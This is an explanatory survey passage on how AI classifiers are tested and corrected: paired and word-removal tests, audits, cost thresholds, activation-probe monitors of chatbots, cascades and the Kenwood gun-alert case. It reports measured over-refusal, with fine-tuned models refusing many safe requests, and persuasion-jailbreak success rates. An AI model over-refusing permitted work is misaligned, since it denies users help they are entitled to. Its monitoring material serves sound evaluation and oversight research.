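*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method and software tool that includes both kinds of test. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, like the wording test above. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Neither requires knowing the correct label for the original item, so both work on large amounts of unlabelled text.

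Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to commercial services that classify text as positive or negative. When the researchers swapped one place name for another, Google's service changed its label for 20.8% of tweets. When they added an insult such as "You are lame", its rating became noticeably more positive for 34.6% of tweets. Those services date from 2019, but the method is still in use. In a small trial, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people who didn't.

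### How recent benchmarks use pairs

Many of the benchmarks in earlier sections derive from these methods, including HateCheck, CB-Bench and the sets of three protein-design requests in RefusalBench. Some newer benchmarks keep the difference between paired examples very small. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), a test of models that read both text and images, most of the 57 text pairs differ in a single word or word fragment.

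*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on whether the model understood the request, which helps explain a failure. Its benchmark, RiskCueBench, expresses each of 120 high-risk purposes in four ways, with or without concrete context and with or without explicit words about risk. Each of 25 models first had to state what a request was for and then, separately, respond to it. The researchers compared responses only where the model had identified the purpose correctly under both wordings, so misunderstanding the request can't easily explain a difference.

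Adding context lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 30.8). It also appeared to raise the rate of unsafe cooperation by 10.7 points, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance in one of the two analyses. Adding explicit risk words had no clear effect in the same analysis. The models' behaviour therefore seems to depend on wording even when they understand the purpose. The practical danger is harder to judge because the researchers deliberately left out usable detail, and some requests only ask for an assessment of a risky plan.

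### Changing only the wording

A wording test is valid only if changing the wording leaves the stakes the same. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 9,346 emergency cases to see whether models would change the urgency level. It left out another 22 cases, such as problems in pregnancy, because the swap would have made no medical sense.

Other changes carry information less obviously. For example, if a tester adds that an ambulance crew called ahead, that detail suggests the patient may well be sicker. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias* therefore calls every change of label "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserves "potential bias" for changes caused by details with no clinical relevance. A tester needs someone who knows the field to decide which details are irrelevant.

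Automatic checks are a weak substitute. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 harmless prompts with five rewordings of each original. ParaGuard includes a rewording if a small language model rates its similarity to the original at 0.60 or higher, out of a maximum of 1. Such a check might accept the orders for the office water cooler and the dialysis unit as rewordings of each other, despite their different stakes, because both are for the same job and share more than half their words.

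### Removing words

In a word-removal test, the tester deletes part of a text and checks whether the label changes. If deleting "DEAD!!" changes an order's label from critical to routine, the label depended on that word.

Dependence on a word isn't necessarily a mistake, because the word may be the decisive fact, as "dialysis" is in the carbon filter order. Likewise, the probes that failed once researchers had removed the most predictive words may have been relying on decisive facts. Testers can check by giving the shortened texts to people. If people can still identify the critical items and the system can't, the system was relying too heavily on the missing words.

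Deleting text can also disrupt a system just by making the text odd. Srirag and colleagues checked for this in their triage study by deleting later parts of the conversations as well as the opening exchange. The later deletions changed almost nothing, so the effect of removing the opening wasn't just a reaction to a gap.

A test that removes one word or phrase at a time can miss a cue if another cue in the text leads to the same label. If an order contains both "dialysis" and "renal ward", a system might flag it because of either phrase alone. Deleting one would leave the label unchanged, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the phrase didn't matter.

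### Searching for groups with many errors

Paired and word-removal tests require the tester to suspect a particular cue. Slice discovery is an automated search for unsuspected patterns. It looks for groups of similar items, called slices, on which a system makes unusually many errors.

According to *GH-ESD* (2025), most methods either combine known attributes, such as building and type of equipment, or group items by their representations, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar items get similar numbers. *Domino* (2022) looks for slices of items that have similar numbers and frequent errors, then describes each slice in words. For the work orders, one description might be "water treatment in clinical buildings". *Domino* assesses slices by whether the system does worse on them and whether their items have something recognizable in common. It needs only the system's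 outputs, so outsiders can use it on a commercial product.

People can guide software that searches for patterns in a classifier's errors. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on classifiers of toxic comments. The software picks errors that may belong together, and a person checks whether they share a pattern. The software learned to recognize several of these patterns using labels for only 2–10% of the items.

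All of these methods need errors that somebody has already identified. If the answer key also marks the dialysis order as routine, the search will treat the system's label as correct.

A search that examines many groups will also find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a system has a 5% error rate everywhere, and a search examines 200 groups of 50 items each. On average, seven or eight of those groups will still show an error rate of 12% or more. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats the groups that such searches find as candidates, which a tester must validate separately. The simplest way is to collect new items from the group and measure the error rate again.

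A system may do poorly on a confirmed slice for reasons other than wording. The items may be harder for everyone, as with the subtle hip fractures, or the labels may be poor. A paired test on items from the slice can show whether the wording is responsible.

### Planting known cases in a live queue

Tests on a prepared collection may leave out parts of the process, such as the program that extracts the label or the person who reviews doubtful items. To test the whole process, a tester can plant critical orders in the live queue and count how many reach the right person. Someone has to withdraw each planted order before a technician acts on it, or the test could interrupt treatment.

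Planted cases are useful because real ones are rare. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of classifiers for patients' queries, found only 28 queries of the highest severity on one safety scale and 2 on another in real logs. The researchers kept all of these for testing and had a language model rewrite milder queries into severe ones for training. Testers may have to create planted cases in a similar way. These cases would then share the weaknesses of artificial examples, and a system might recognize them by their style.

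The result depends on which cases the tester plants. System B, from the worked example on measures, catches all the critical orders that sound alarming and half of those that sound mild. Nine in ten real critical orders sound alarming, so its recall is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. If a tester plants 20 alarming orders and 20 mild ones, System B will catch about 30 of the 40, a recall of 75%. Both figures are correct for their own mix of orders, but to convert one to the other, the tester must know what share of real critical orders sound mild. That share is hard to measure because the orders the system has missed are the hardest to count.

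Testers can use planted cases to learn whether a system misses a certain kind of order and roughly how often, but not to count the real orders it has missed or to detect a kind of mistake they never thought to test for.

### Auditing the items marked routine

To find unexpected mistakes, someone has to read real items that the system has dismissed. This is difficult because nearly all of them really are routine.

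Suppose a system has marked 10,000 work orders routine, and 5 of them are critical. If an auditor reads 300 at random, each critical order has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all five are left out is about 0.97⁵, or 86%, so the auditor has only about a 14% chance of finding one or more. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to read about 4,500 orders.

Finding no critical items in a random sample is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, if an auditor finds none in a sample of *n*, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 5% of samples would contain no critical items. For 300 orders, solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate *p* of 0.99%, close to 3/300. Finding no critical orders among the 300 is therefore compatible with about 100 missed critical orders among the 10,000, as many as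 System A missed by labelling everything routine.

The auditor can do better by sampling more heavily where a mistake would matter most. Suppose 1,000 of the orders concern equipment that patients depend on, and four of the five critical orders are among them.

| Group | Orders | Critical orders | Orders sampled | Each sampled order stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment patients depend on | 1,000 | 4 | 200 | 5 orders |
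| Everything else | 9,000 | 1 | 100 | 90 orders |

The auditor still reads 300 orders, but the chance of finding at least one critical order rises from 14% to about 60%.

The sample no longer represents the whole queue, so the auditor must reweight the result. If the audit finds one critical order among the patient equipment and none elsewhere, the estimate is 1 × 5 + 0 × 90 = 5 missed orders. Without the weights, the auditor would estimate 33 missed orders from one find in 300.

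Sampling from the risky group makes mistakes easier to find, but this audit gives a less certain estimate of how many there are in total. The auditor now reads only 100 orders from the larger group. If the auditor finds no missed orders there, the rule of three means the rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 270 missed orders. Finding just one would add 90 to the estimate.

Auditors should select the risky group of orders using information other than the wording, such as the hospital's equipment register. If they pick orders that contain alarming words, they will miss the mild-sounding ones, just as the classifier did.

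### Scoring air traffic errors by their consequences

Testers need a way to count the errors they find, but ordinary scores treat all errors alike. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) developed an alternative for air traffic control in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss* that they presented it on October 24, 2026, at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

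In the main test, a language model reads a transcript of a controller's instruction and extracts the actions and details. An invented example is "Speedbird one two nine, after landing hold short of runway two seven, contact ground on one two one decimal eight", which tells a pilot to stop before runway 27 and call the ground controller on a certain radio frequency. If a system records "runway two two", 19 of the 20 words are right, for a score of 95%, but the aircraft could roll onto a runway that another plane is using. Getting one digit of the frequency wrong also gives a score of 95%, but the pilot will probably just have to ask again.

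Chang and colleagues give each detail a weight. The aircraft's call sign and the runway have a weight of 1.0, a condition such as "after landing" 0.5, the frequency 0.4 and the name of the controller's unit 0.2. The score for each action is a weighted geometric mean, which for practical purposes comes to:

score = 0.00001^(weight of the wrong details ÷ weight of all the details)

An action with no errors scores 1, and one that the system fails to identify scores 0. For "hold short", the detail weights add up to 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, so a wrong runway gives a score of 0.00001^(1.0 ÷ 2.5) = 0.01. For "contact ground", they add up to 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6, so a wrong frequency gives a score of 0.00001^(0.4 ÷ 1.6) = 0.06. The overall score is a weighted average, with weights of 1.0 for the runway instruction and 0.3 for the radio call.

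| | Wrong runway | Wrong frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Words correct | 95% | 95% |
| Score for "hold short" | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Score for "contact ground" | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Overall score | (1.0 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1.00) ÷ 1.3 = 0.24 | (1.0 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.06) ÷ 1.3 = 0.78 |

With an ordinary weighted average, "hold short" would still have scored 0.60 with the wrong runway, because the correct details would have partly offset the error. The geometric mean largely prevents this.

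The constant 0.00001 is needed only because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but it also affects how harsh the score is. Chang and colleagues report that changing it did not change their scores or rankings. However, the formula shows that a constant of 0.001 would raise the "hold short" score from 0.01 to 0.06, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the exact figures.

#### The controllers' role

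The weights come from 40 air traffic controllers, 30 in China and five each in Singapore and India. They rated from 0 to 10 how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each type of detail. Runways averaged 8.8 and radio frequencies 3.9, and the researchers converted the averages into a few round weights. Five controllers also labelled the 500 real instructions in the test.

To check the formula, the researchers asked controllers to rate how well 200 model outputs preserved the meaning of the instruction. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the new score, 0.59 with the ordinary weighted average and 0.44 with F1, a standard score that combines missed and wrongly added details. In another check, controllers chose the safer of two outputs. The output they chose had the higher new score 76% of the time and the higher F1 41% of the time. This comparison put F1 at a disadvantage, because the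 researchers had picked pairs in which the output with the higher F1 had lost something critical.

The weights depend on which controllers the researchers ask. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of ground traffic at Singapore's Changi airport, based its weights on five controllers from a Beijing tower. It gave conditions a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.5 in the later paper. The earlier study also shows how an average can hide a weakness. The model qwen-plus had an overall F1 of 0.64 but extracted fewer than about one in five runways correctly, and runways were only one of the 11 types of detail in the average.

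#### Results

Chang, Pham and colleagues tested eight models with no worked examples in the prompt. The best, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 0.74 and a consequence score of 0.54, and it got 44% of the instructions completely right. The consequence score is lower partly because the new formula is harsher, so changes in ranking are more informative than the gap between the two scores. GPT-5.1 had a higher F1 than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.72 versus 0.67) but a lower consequence score (0.45 versus 0.49), so someone choosing between them by F1 would have picked the model that lost more of the important details.

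Voss writes that models scored a perfect 1.0 on standard measures while misidentifying a runway. But under the paper's rules, a wrong runway also lowers F1, so "near-perfect" is easier to defend.

A second test used readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. The models had to judge whether each of 1,000 readbacks was correct and, if not, how dangerous the error was. GPT-4o-mini and qwen-plus told correct readbacks from incorrect ones about equally well, at 79% and 78%. But GPT-4o-mini rated the danger too low in 46% of all cases and qwen-plus in only 5%. Only the 700 incorrect readbacks could be underrated, so GPT-4o-mini underrated about two thirds of them.

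A system that rarely underrates danger can still be inaccurate. Llama-3.1-8B underrated only 3% of cases, but it chose the right level of danger just 24% of the time, so most of its mistakes overrated the danger. Extra training that gave more weight to critical details raised its accuracy to 94%, though it then underrated 8% of cases. Chang and colleagues conclude that none of the systems is reliable enough for real air traffic control.

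### When the test itself is wrong

Language models now write and grade many of these tests, and their labels may be wrong. In RiskCueBench, three language models labelled 32,000 outputs, and an AI-assisted process settled the most serious disagreements. Wang and colleagues then had people label 400 of the outputs. These people agreed with the final labels 76.5% of the time on unsafe cooperation, but only 40% of the time on a five-level safety score. The sample included extra borderline cases, so agreement on the whole collection is probably higher. Random labelling errors would mostly shrink the measured difference between two wordings, but a model grader may itself respond to surface cues and create a false one.

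The grader's instructions also affect the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied only the wording of one grading model's prompt, and the measured rate of harmful answers changed by up to 24 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences these benchmarks report between models. Two results are comparable only if the same grader produced both with the same prompt.

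Experts don't fully agree with one another, which limits how well any system can score. *CG-Probes* reports a weighted kappa of 0.78 among oncologists on one safety scale, and 0.73 between GPT-5.4 and the clinicians' labels. The model's score is well below a perfect 1 but close to the experts' agreement with each other. The controllers were also split when a readback left out a condition, with half calling the error "high" risk and 38% calling it "critical", the next level up. A test that accepts only "high" will count some reasonable answers as wrong.

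Many tests contain equal numbers of each kind of case so that rare errors appear often enough to measure. Errors make up 70% of the readback test, and Chang and colleagues warn against using it to estimate performance in live traffic. As with HateCheck, a system's alarms could be mostly correct on the test but mostly false in live use, where bad readbacks are much rarer.

The answer format can also create errors or hide them, as in the dispute over ChatGPT Health. The air traffic test has a similar weakness. Four of its models scored only 21% on average for extracting compass headings, because the test required the exact phrase in the exact field. In 93 instructions with a numerical heading, the same models had kept the number 74% to 94% of the time, often in a neighbouring field. A program that searched both fields could have recovered most of those headings.

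## What reduces these mistakes in a running system?

An organization can reduce these mistakes by moving the threshold, adding a second check, retraining the model or sending some cases to people. Moving the threshold takes the least work because it needs no new model.

### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a classifier gives a work order a probability *p* of being critical. If the hospital flags the order, it risks a false alarm, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of one false alarm. If the hospital doesn't flag it, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of one missed critical order. Flagging is cheaper when *p* × C_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

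*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, the threshold is 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%. The hospital should then check even an order that is 99.7% likely to be routine. The formula assumes that correct labels cause no harm and that staff have time to check everything the system flags.

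It also assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the orders with a score of 2% really are critical. The tone-only classifier in the earlier training example gave mild-sounding orders a 2% chance of being critical, but half of its training orders were critical. In a real queue of 10,000 orders, perhaps only 100 are. If tone matches stakes as often as it did in training, the queue looks like this:

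| | Alarming tone | Mild tone |
|---|---|---|
| Critical orders | 98 | 2 |
| Routine orders | 198 | 9,702 |
| Score learned in training | 98% | 2% |
| Share that are really critical | 33% | 0.02% |

With the scores from training, every order is above the 0.2% threshold, so the hospital flags all 10,000 and gets 9,900 false alarms. If an engineer corrects the scores to match the real shares, the hospital flags only the 296 alarming orders, with 198 false alarms and two misses. If each miss counts as 500 false alarms, the total falls from 9,900 to 198 + 2 × 500 = 1,198.

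One of those two misses could be the dialysis filter. Its corrected score of 0.02% is right as an average over all mild-sounding orders but badly wrong for this one, which anyone who understood the word "dialysis" would rate as almost certainly critical. No threshold can separate it from the 9,702 routine orders with the same score, so the hospital needs a classifier that uses the decisive fact, in this case that the filter is for dialysis.

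### Who should set the costs?

People have to judge how many false alarms are as bad as one missed dialysis order, because data about a classifier can't show this. Scientists make a similar judgment when they accept a hypothesis, since evidence never proves one completely and they have to decide how much is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

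Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Commercial moderation services work roughly this way when they return a score and let each customer choose the threshold.

But value judgments can affect the score too. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists face the same question earlier, when they choose methods and describe their evidence. One of her examples was a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, where pathologists disagreed about which liver slides showed tumours. Calling a borderline slide benign raises the chance of missing a real danger. People who label training data for a classifier make the same kind of choice with each borderline work order, and a hospital can't undo all of those choices by moving the threshold later.

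A software vendor is poorly placed to choose the ratio alone, because it neither does the wasted work nor suffers the injuries. False alarms mostly affect technicians and misses mostly affect patients, so a hospital that consulted only one group would probably get a biased answer. The hospital could ask people with relevant experience, as researchers did when they had controllers rate air traffic errors, but those weights changed when the researchers asked different controllers. A hospital could therefore try several plausible ratios and see whether its decisions change. It could also write down the ratio it chose so that others can challenge it.

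### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to make a classifier respond directly to stakes. They trained probes to recognize conversations in which a chatbot's response could have serious real-world consequences. These include harmful requests, but also ordinary questions about medicine or money.

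When they simply asked GPT-4o for examples, its high-stakes and low-stakes messages relied too much on particular words. They then used a longer process:

1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, about the same field and kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another class loses interest in its compost bin.
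2. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote messages that someone might send to a chatbot, in four languages and in tones such as angry, polite and vulnerable. The two messages in a pair had to be as similar as their situations allowed.
3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence. The researchers dropped messages with middling stakes (4 to 7) or confidence below 8.
4. The researchers trained a classifier that only counted words, looked at which words it relied on most, and removed messages dominated by them. "Crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes.

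This left about 8,000 messages. The researchers report that word counting was 88.9% accurate on their training data, so plenty of verbal cues probably remained.

The probes were tested on six collections of other texts, including medical reports, doctor-patient conversations and requests for harmful help. The best design had an average AUROC of 0.916, close to the 0.929 of Llama-3.3-70B, which read each conversation and judged its stakes but used much more compute. A classifier based on word statistics, trained on the same messages as the probe, did far worse on these collections. The probe had therefore learned more than vocabulary, and what it learned applied to unfamiliar text, unlike the harmful-request probes that failed on new collections.

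GPT-4o also labelled the test texts, and the researchers again dropped the ambiguous ones. If GPT-4o misses a certain kind of danger, the probe could have learned to miss it too without lowering its test score. Members of the research team checked 20 texts per collection and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. So the labels seem reasonable, but "high-stakes" is not sharply defined even for people.

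#### "Emergency exit" and "minor wound"

The researchers also wrote roughly 100 difficult messages by hand. In one, a person had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and asked whether that was wrong. The probe flagged this message as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency", so it failed what was in effect a small paired test.

Other cues lowered the score of messages that deserved a high one. Jokes sometimes did this, as did ethical language in requests for help with "responsible money laundering". Combining a request for instructions on harassing people with a request for a Barcelona travel plan also lowered the score. Mild phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes misled the probe in serious situations, so a message about a minor wound on a patient whose blood doesn't clot could get too low a score.

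The probe's scores were usually lower than GPT-4o's ratings, so an operator would have to recalibrate them before using the cost formula. The probe did worst on social media posts about mental health, where nearly every language model in the comparison beat it. The researchers don't know why.

#### A million conversations

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. In live traffic, high-stakes conversations may be rare. If there were 1,000 of them among a million, and the same rates applied, the results would be:

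| | Best probe | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations caught | 430 | 550 |
| High-stakes conversations missed | 570 | 450 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 4% | 5% |

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work as the only monitor where a false alarm directly affects a user. For example, if a company suspended every account the probe flagged, about 24 of every 25 suspensions would be wrong.

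A rate of 1% is a common benchmark, but it may be far too strict if misses do serious harm. In this example, 0.1% of conversations are high-stakes, so the average calibrated score is also 0.1%. The 0.2% threshold from the cost formula would flag any conversation scoring above about twice the average. That would catch more of the 1,000 high-stakes conversations but could produce hundreds of thousands of false alarms, too many for people to check.

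### Cheap screening and expensive checks

A cascade makes it affordable to flag so many conversations. A cheap classifier screens every conversation and sends only the ones it flags to a more expensive model or a person. A false alarm at the first stage then leads only to a second check.

A probe suits the first stage because it uses activations the chatbot has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations for each word or word fragment, while a separate model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many.

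In their experiment, the probe scored every conversation, and a language model also scored a share of them, choosing those with probe scores closest to the median, where the researchers expected the probe to be least certain. They averaged the two scores where both were available. Applying a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to only 40% of the conversations worked as well as applying it to all of them. In general, these cascades of a probe and a language model performed as well as the stronger language models at a half to a third of the cost, but they did not beat the best one, Llama-3.3-70B.

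Some cascades did better than either part alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests the two made different mistakes. But adding Gemma-3-1B without fine-tuning made the results much worse.

The selection rule worked partly because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, which put the median score near the boundary between the two groups. If only one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, the median conversation is clearly routine, and the uncertain ones score near the top. McKenzie and colleagues wouldn't recommend this rule for a deployed system.

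A live cascade could instead pass everything above a low threshold to the second stage. Suppose the first stage passes on 90% of the 1,000 high-stakes conversations and 20% of the rest, and the second stage flags 80% of the high-stakes conversations it receives and 1% of the others.

| | High-stakes | Low-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Passed to the second stage | 900 | 199,800 |
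| Flagged by the second stage | 720 | 1,998 |

At these invented rates, the cascade catches more high-stakes conversations than the single probe and raises a fifth as many false alarms. But 100 high-stakes conversations never reach the second stage, and improving that stage can't recover them. If the first stage relies on tone, those 100 will be mostly the mild-sounding ones. A second stage that also relies on tone will miss more of the mild-sounding conversations that do reach it. A cascade is therefore better at removing false alarms caused by surface cues than at finding cases that both stages misjudge.

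#### Probes in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all developed probes to monitor their own models. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares the three designs. They differ in how they combine evidence across a text, which affects how easily a single alarming word can trigger them. Anthropic's probe uses a running average. Google's weighs the words within short stretches of text, then takes the highest result. OpenAI's combines a learned weighting of the words with a decay. McKenzie and colleagues had found that taking the highest score of any single word biased a probe towards the most alarming word, and that designs that used the whole text usually did better.

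Probes can still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. One remedy is to follow the user's message with an instruction describing what the monitor should look for, and to have the probe read the model's activations at that instruction. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), Tillman and Mossing showed in 2025 that this improves monitoring on unfamiliar data, but they did not show why. The instruction might help simply because it gets the model to start classifying the message, or because it names a specific criterion. *Prompted to Discriminate* tries to separate these explanations by varying one part of the instruction at a time.

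Another line of work makes the monitor's decisions easier to inspect. *GateWatch* (2026) replaces the probe's thousands of weights with short logical rules about which concepts are present. An engineer reading such a rule might notice that it depends on emergencies in general, so it would flag the food delivery. These rules can also express combinations that a weighted sum can't, such as flagging a text that contains exactly one of two concepts. However, they are less accurate than the best ordinary probe.

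### Training a model to consider consequences

Wu and colleagues built CB-Bench, the test that varies how a request sounds independently of how dangerous it is to answer. They also tried to eliminate these mistakes through training. Their training set, CS-Chain, contains 4,000 requests, each with an answer that begins with reasoning about what could happen if the model complied. A larger model wrote five answers to each request. The researchers kept requests with at least one safe answer and picked one answer for each.

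They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on CS-Chain and on two control sets based on the same pool of requests. SafeChain has general safety reasoning without CS-Chain's focus on consequences, and WithoutChain has the SafeChain answers with the reasoning removed. The table shows results on the misleading requests in CB-Bench. Lower is better in every column.

| Model and training | Answered dangerous requests that sound innocent | Refused safe requests that sound sensitive | CB-Score |
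|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| No extra training | 60.6% | 26.0% | 0.33 |
| WithoutChain | 14.8% | 68.8% | 0.35 |
| SafeChain | 19.5% | 55.0% | 0.31 |
| CS-Chain | 16.7% | 53.2% | 0.27 |
| **Mistral-7B** | | | |
| No extra training | 70.1% | 17.3% | 0.33 |
| WithoutChain | 8.7% | 74.2% | 0.34 |
| SafeChain | 24.6% | 52.9% | 0.30 |
| CS-Chain | 20.0% | 51.3% | 0.28 |

All three training sets made the models much more cautious. CS-Chain cut the share of dangerous requests that Qwen answered by 44 percentage points, but it also doubled the share of safe requests that Qwen refused, so most of the change looks like a stricter threshold for answering.

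The comparison with SafeChain is a better test of whether reasoning about consequences helps. CS-Chain did better on both kinds of error in both models, which a stricter threshold alone can't explain. But the differences are small. They are 2.8 points on dangerous requests and 1.8 on safe ones for Qwen, and 4.6 and 1.6 for Mistral. CB-Bench has 150 requests of each kind, so the differences for Qwen amount to about four dangerous requests and three safe ones. The larger gap in CB-Score also reflects ratings of how harmful or helpful the responses were.

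The two training sets also came from different teacher models. The model that wrote the CS-Chain answers was much larger than Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which wrote the SafeChain answers. Better writing or judgment by the larger model could account for some or all of the improvement.

Results on other tests are mixed. Qwen answered 70.6% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding requests after CS-Chain training, compared with 68.4% after SafeChain and 65.6% with no extra training. CS-Chain therefore reduced Qwen's refusals on XSTest, although it doubled them on the safe requests in CB-Bench. CS-Chain's advantage over SafeChain was larger for Mistral, which answered 67.9% compared with 62.4%, but Mistral had answered 70.7% before training.

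Qwen answered 18.6% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench after CS-Chain and 19.3% after WithoutChain, a difference within the margin of error. Mistral answered 15.9% after CS-Chain and 6.9% after WithoutChain, but WithoutChain also made it refuse most of the harmless requests in XSTest.

An analysis of Qwen's first few output words gives some support for the intended explanation. The question in a CB-Bench request determines the danger, and only after CS-Chain training did it have clearly more influence than the background sentence. Wu and colleagues caution that this method finds correlations and can't fully explain how a model reasons about consequences.

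A developer can also prompt a model for this kind of reasoning without any training. Qwen answered 65.6% of harmless XSTest requests with no added instruction, 45.7% with a general safety instruction, and 50.0% with an instruction to focus on consequences. Persuasion-based jailbreaks worked 72.8% of the time with no added instruction, 35.0% with the safety instruction, and 27.0% with the consequences instruction. Asking about consequences is apparently better than asking for safety in general, but it still makes the model refuse many more harmless requests than it does with no instruction.

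Anthropic's revised biology classifier also raised fewer false alarms after retraining, but Anthropic had rewritten its rules at the same time.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A classifier can leave uncertain cases undecided. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out that the best rule is to reject an item when the probability of its most likely category is below a fixed level. That level depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Researchers now often call rejection abstention, or deferral when the item goes to a person or a stronger model.

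The same reasoning works when the losses are unequal. Suppose a person can check a work order at a loss of 0.2 units and always gets it right. A false alarm is still a loss of 1 unit, and a miss is a loss of 500.

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as routine | 500 × *p* | *p* is below 0.04% |
| Ask a person | 0.2 | *p* is between 0.04% and 80% |
| Treat as critical without checking | 1 − *p* | *p* is above 80% |

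If the hospital applies this rule to the tone-only classifier's corrected scores, a person checks the 296 alarming orders, which score 33%, but not the 9,704 mild ones, which score 0.02%. Checking costs 296 × 0.2 = 59 units, and the two missed critical orders cost 1,000. Human review removes all the false alarms but neither of the misses, which now account for 94% of the total cost. The rule never sends the dialysis filter order to a person because its score is far from the uncertain range.

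More recent methods have a similar weakness. Some of those in McKenzie and colleagues' review of cascades rely on a model's stated confidence, or ask it the same question several ways and defer when the answers disagree. But a model that consistently responds to the same surface cue will give the same wrong answer each time. In the psychiatric triage study, the chatbots rated their confidence as high for all 23 missed emergencies. Another approach in the review, by Hua and colleagues in 2025, combines several monitors to catch as much as possible within a fixed budget, which can help if one monitor detects what the others miss.

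A hospital can also choose cases for review by a criterion other than the classifier's score, such as whether patients depend on the equipment. In the earlier audit example, 1,000 of the 10,000 orders marked routine were for such equipment, and these included four of the five missed critical orders. Having a person check all 1,000 would cost 200 units and prevent misses worth 2,000. This requires an accurate equipment register connected to the system, reviewers who do better than the classifier, and a way to make sure that their decisions take effect.

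### The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a ride home from football practice outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, an AI system that searches the school's camera images for guns, mistook a bag of Doritos in 16-year-old Taki Allen's hand for a gun. According to a lawsuit described in Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight police officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four boys.

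People had already corrected the mistake by then. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
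| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

A report by Maryland's inspector general for education, quoted in The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag alone. His hand was near his hip or pocket and held an object that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. On either account, the system responded to visual features that often accompany a gun. Reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, so the images apparently showed enough to rule out a threat.

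The report found no sign of bias and stated that the software analyzes only the object, not a person's race. Allen's grandfather still believes racial bias played a part. He also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates, who are Black, had been white.

Deferring to a human when the software was uncertain might not have helped, because the lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Omnilert's staff normally check alerts before the school receives them, and the lawsuit states that they passed this one on. So the first human check failed, but the second succeeded.

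#### Why the cancellation didn't stop the police

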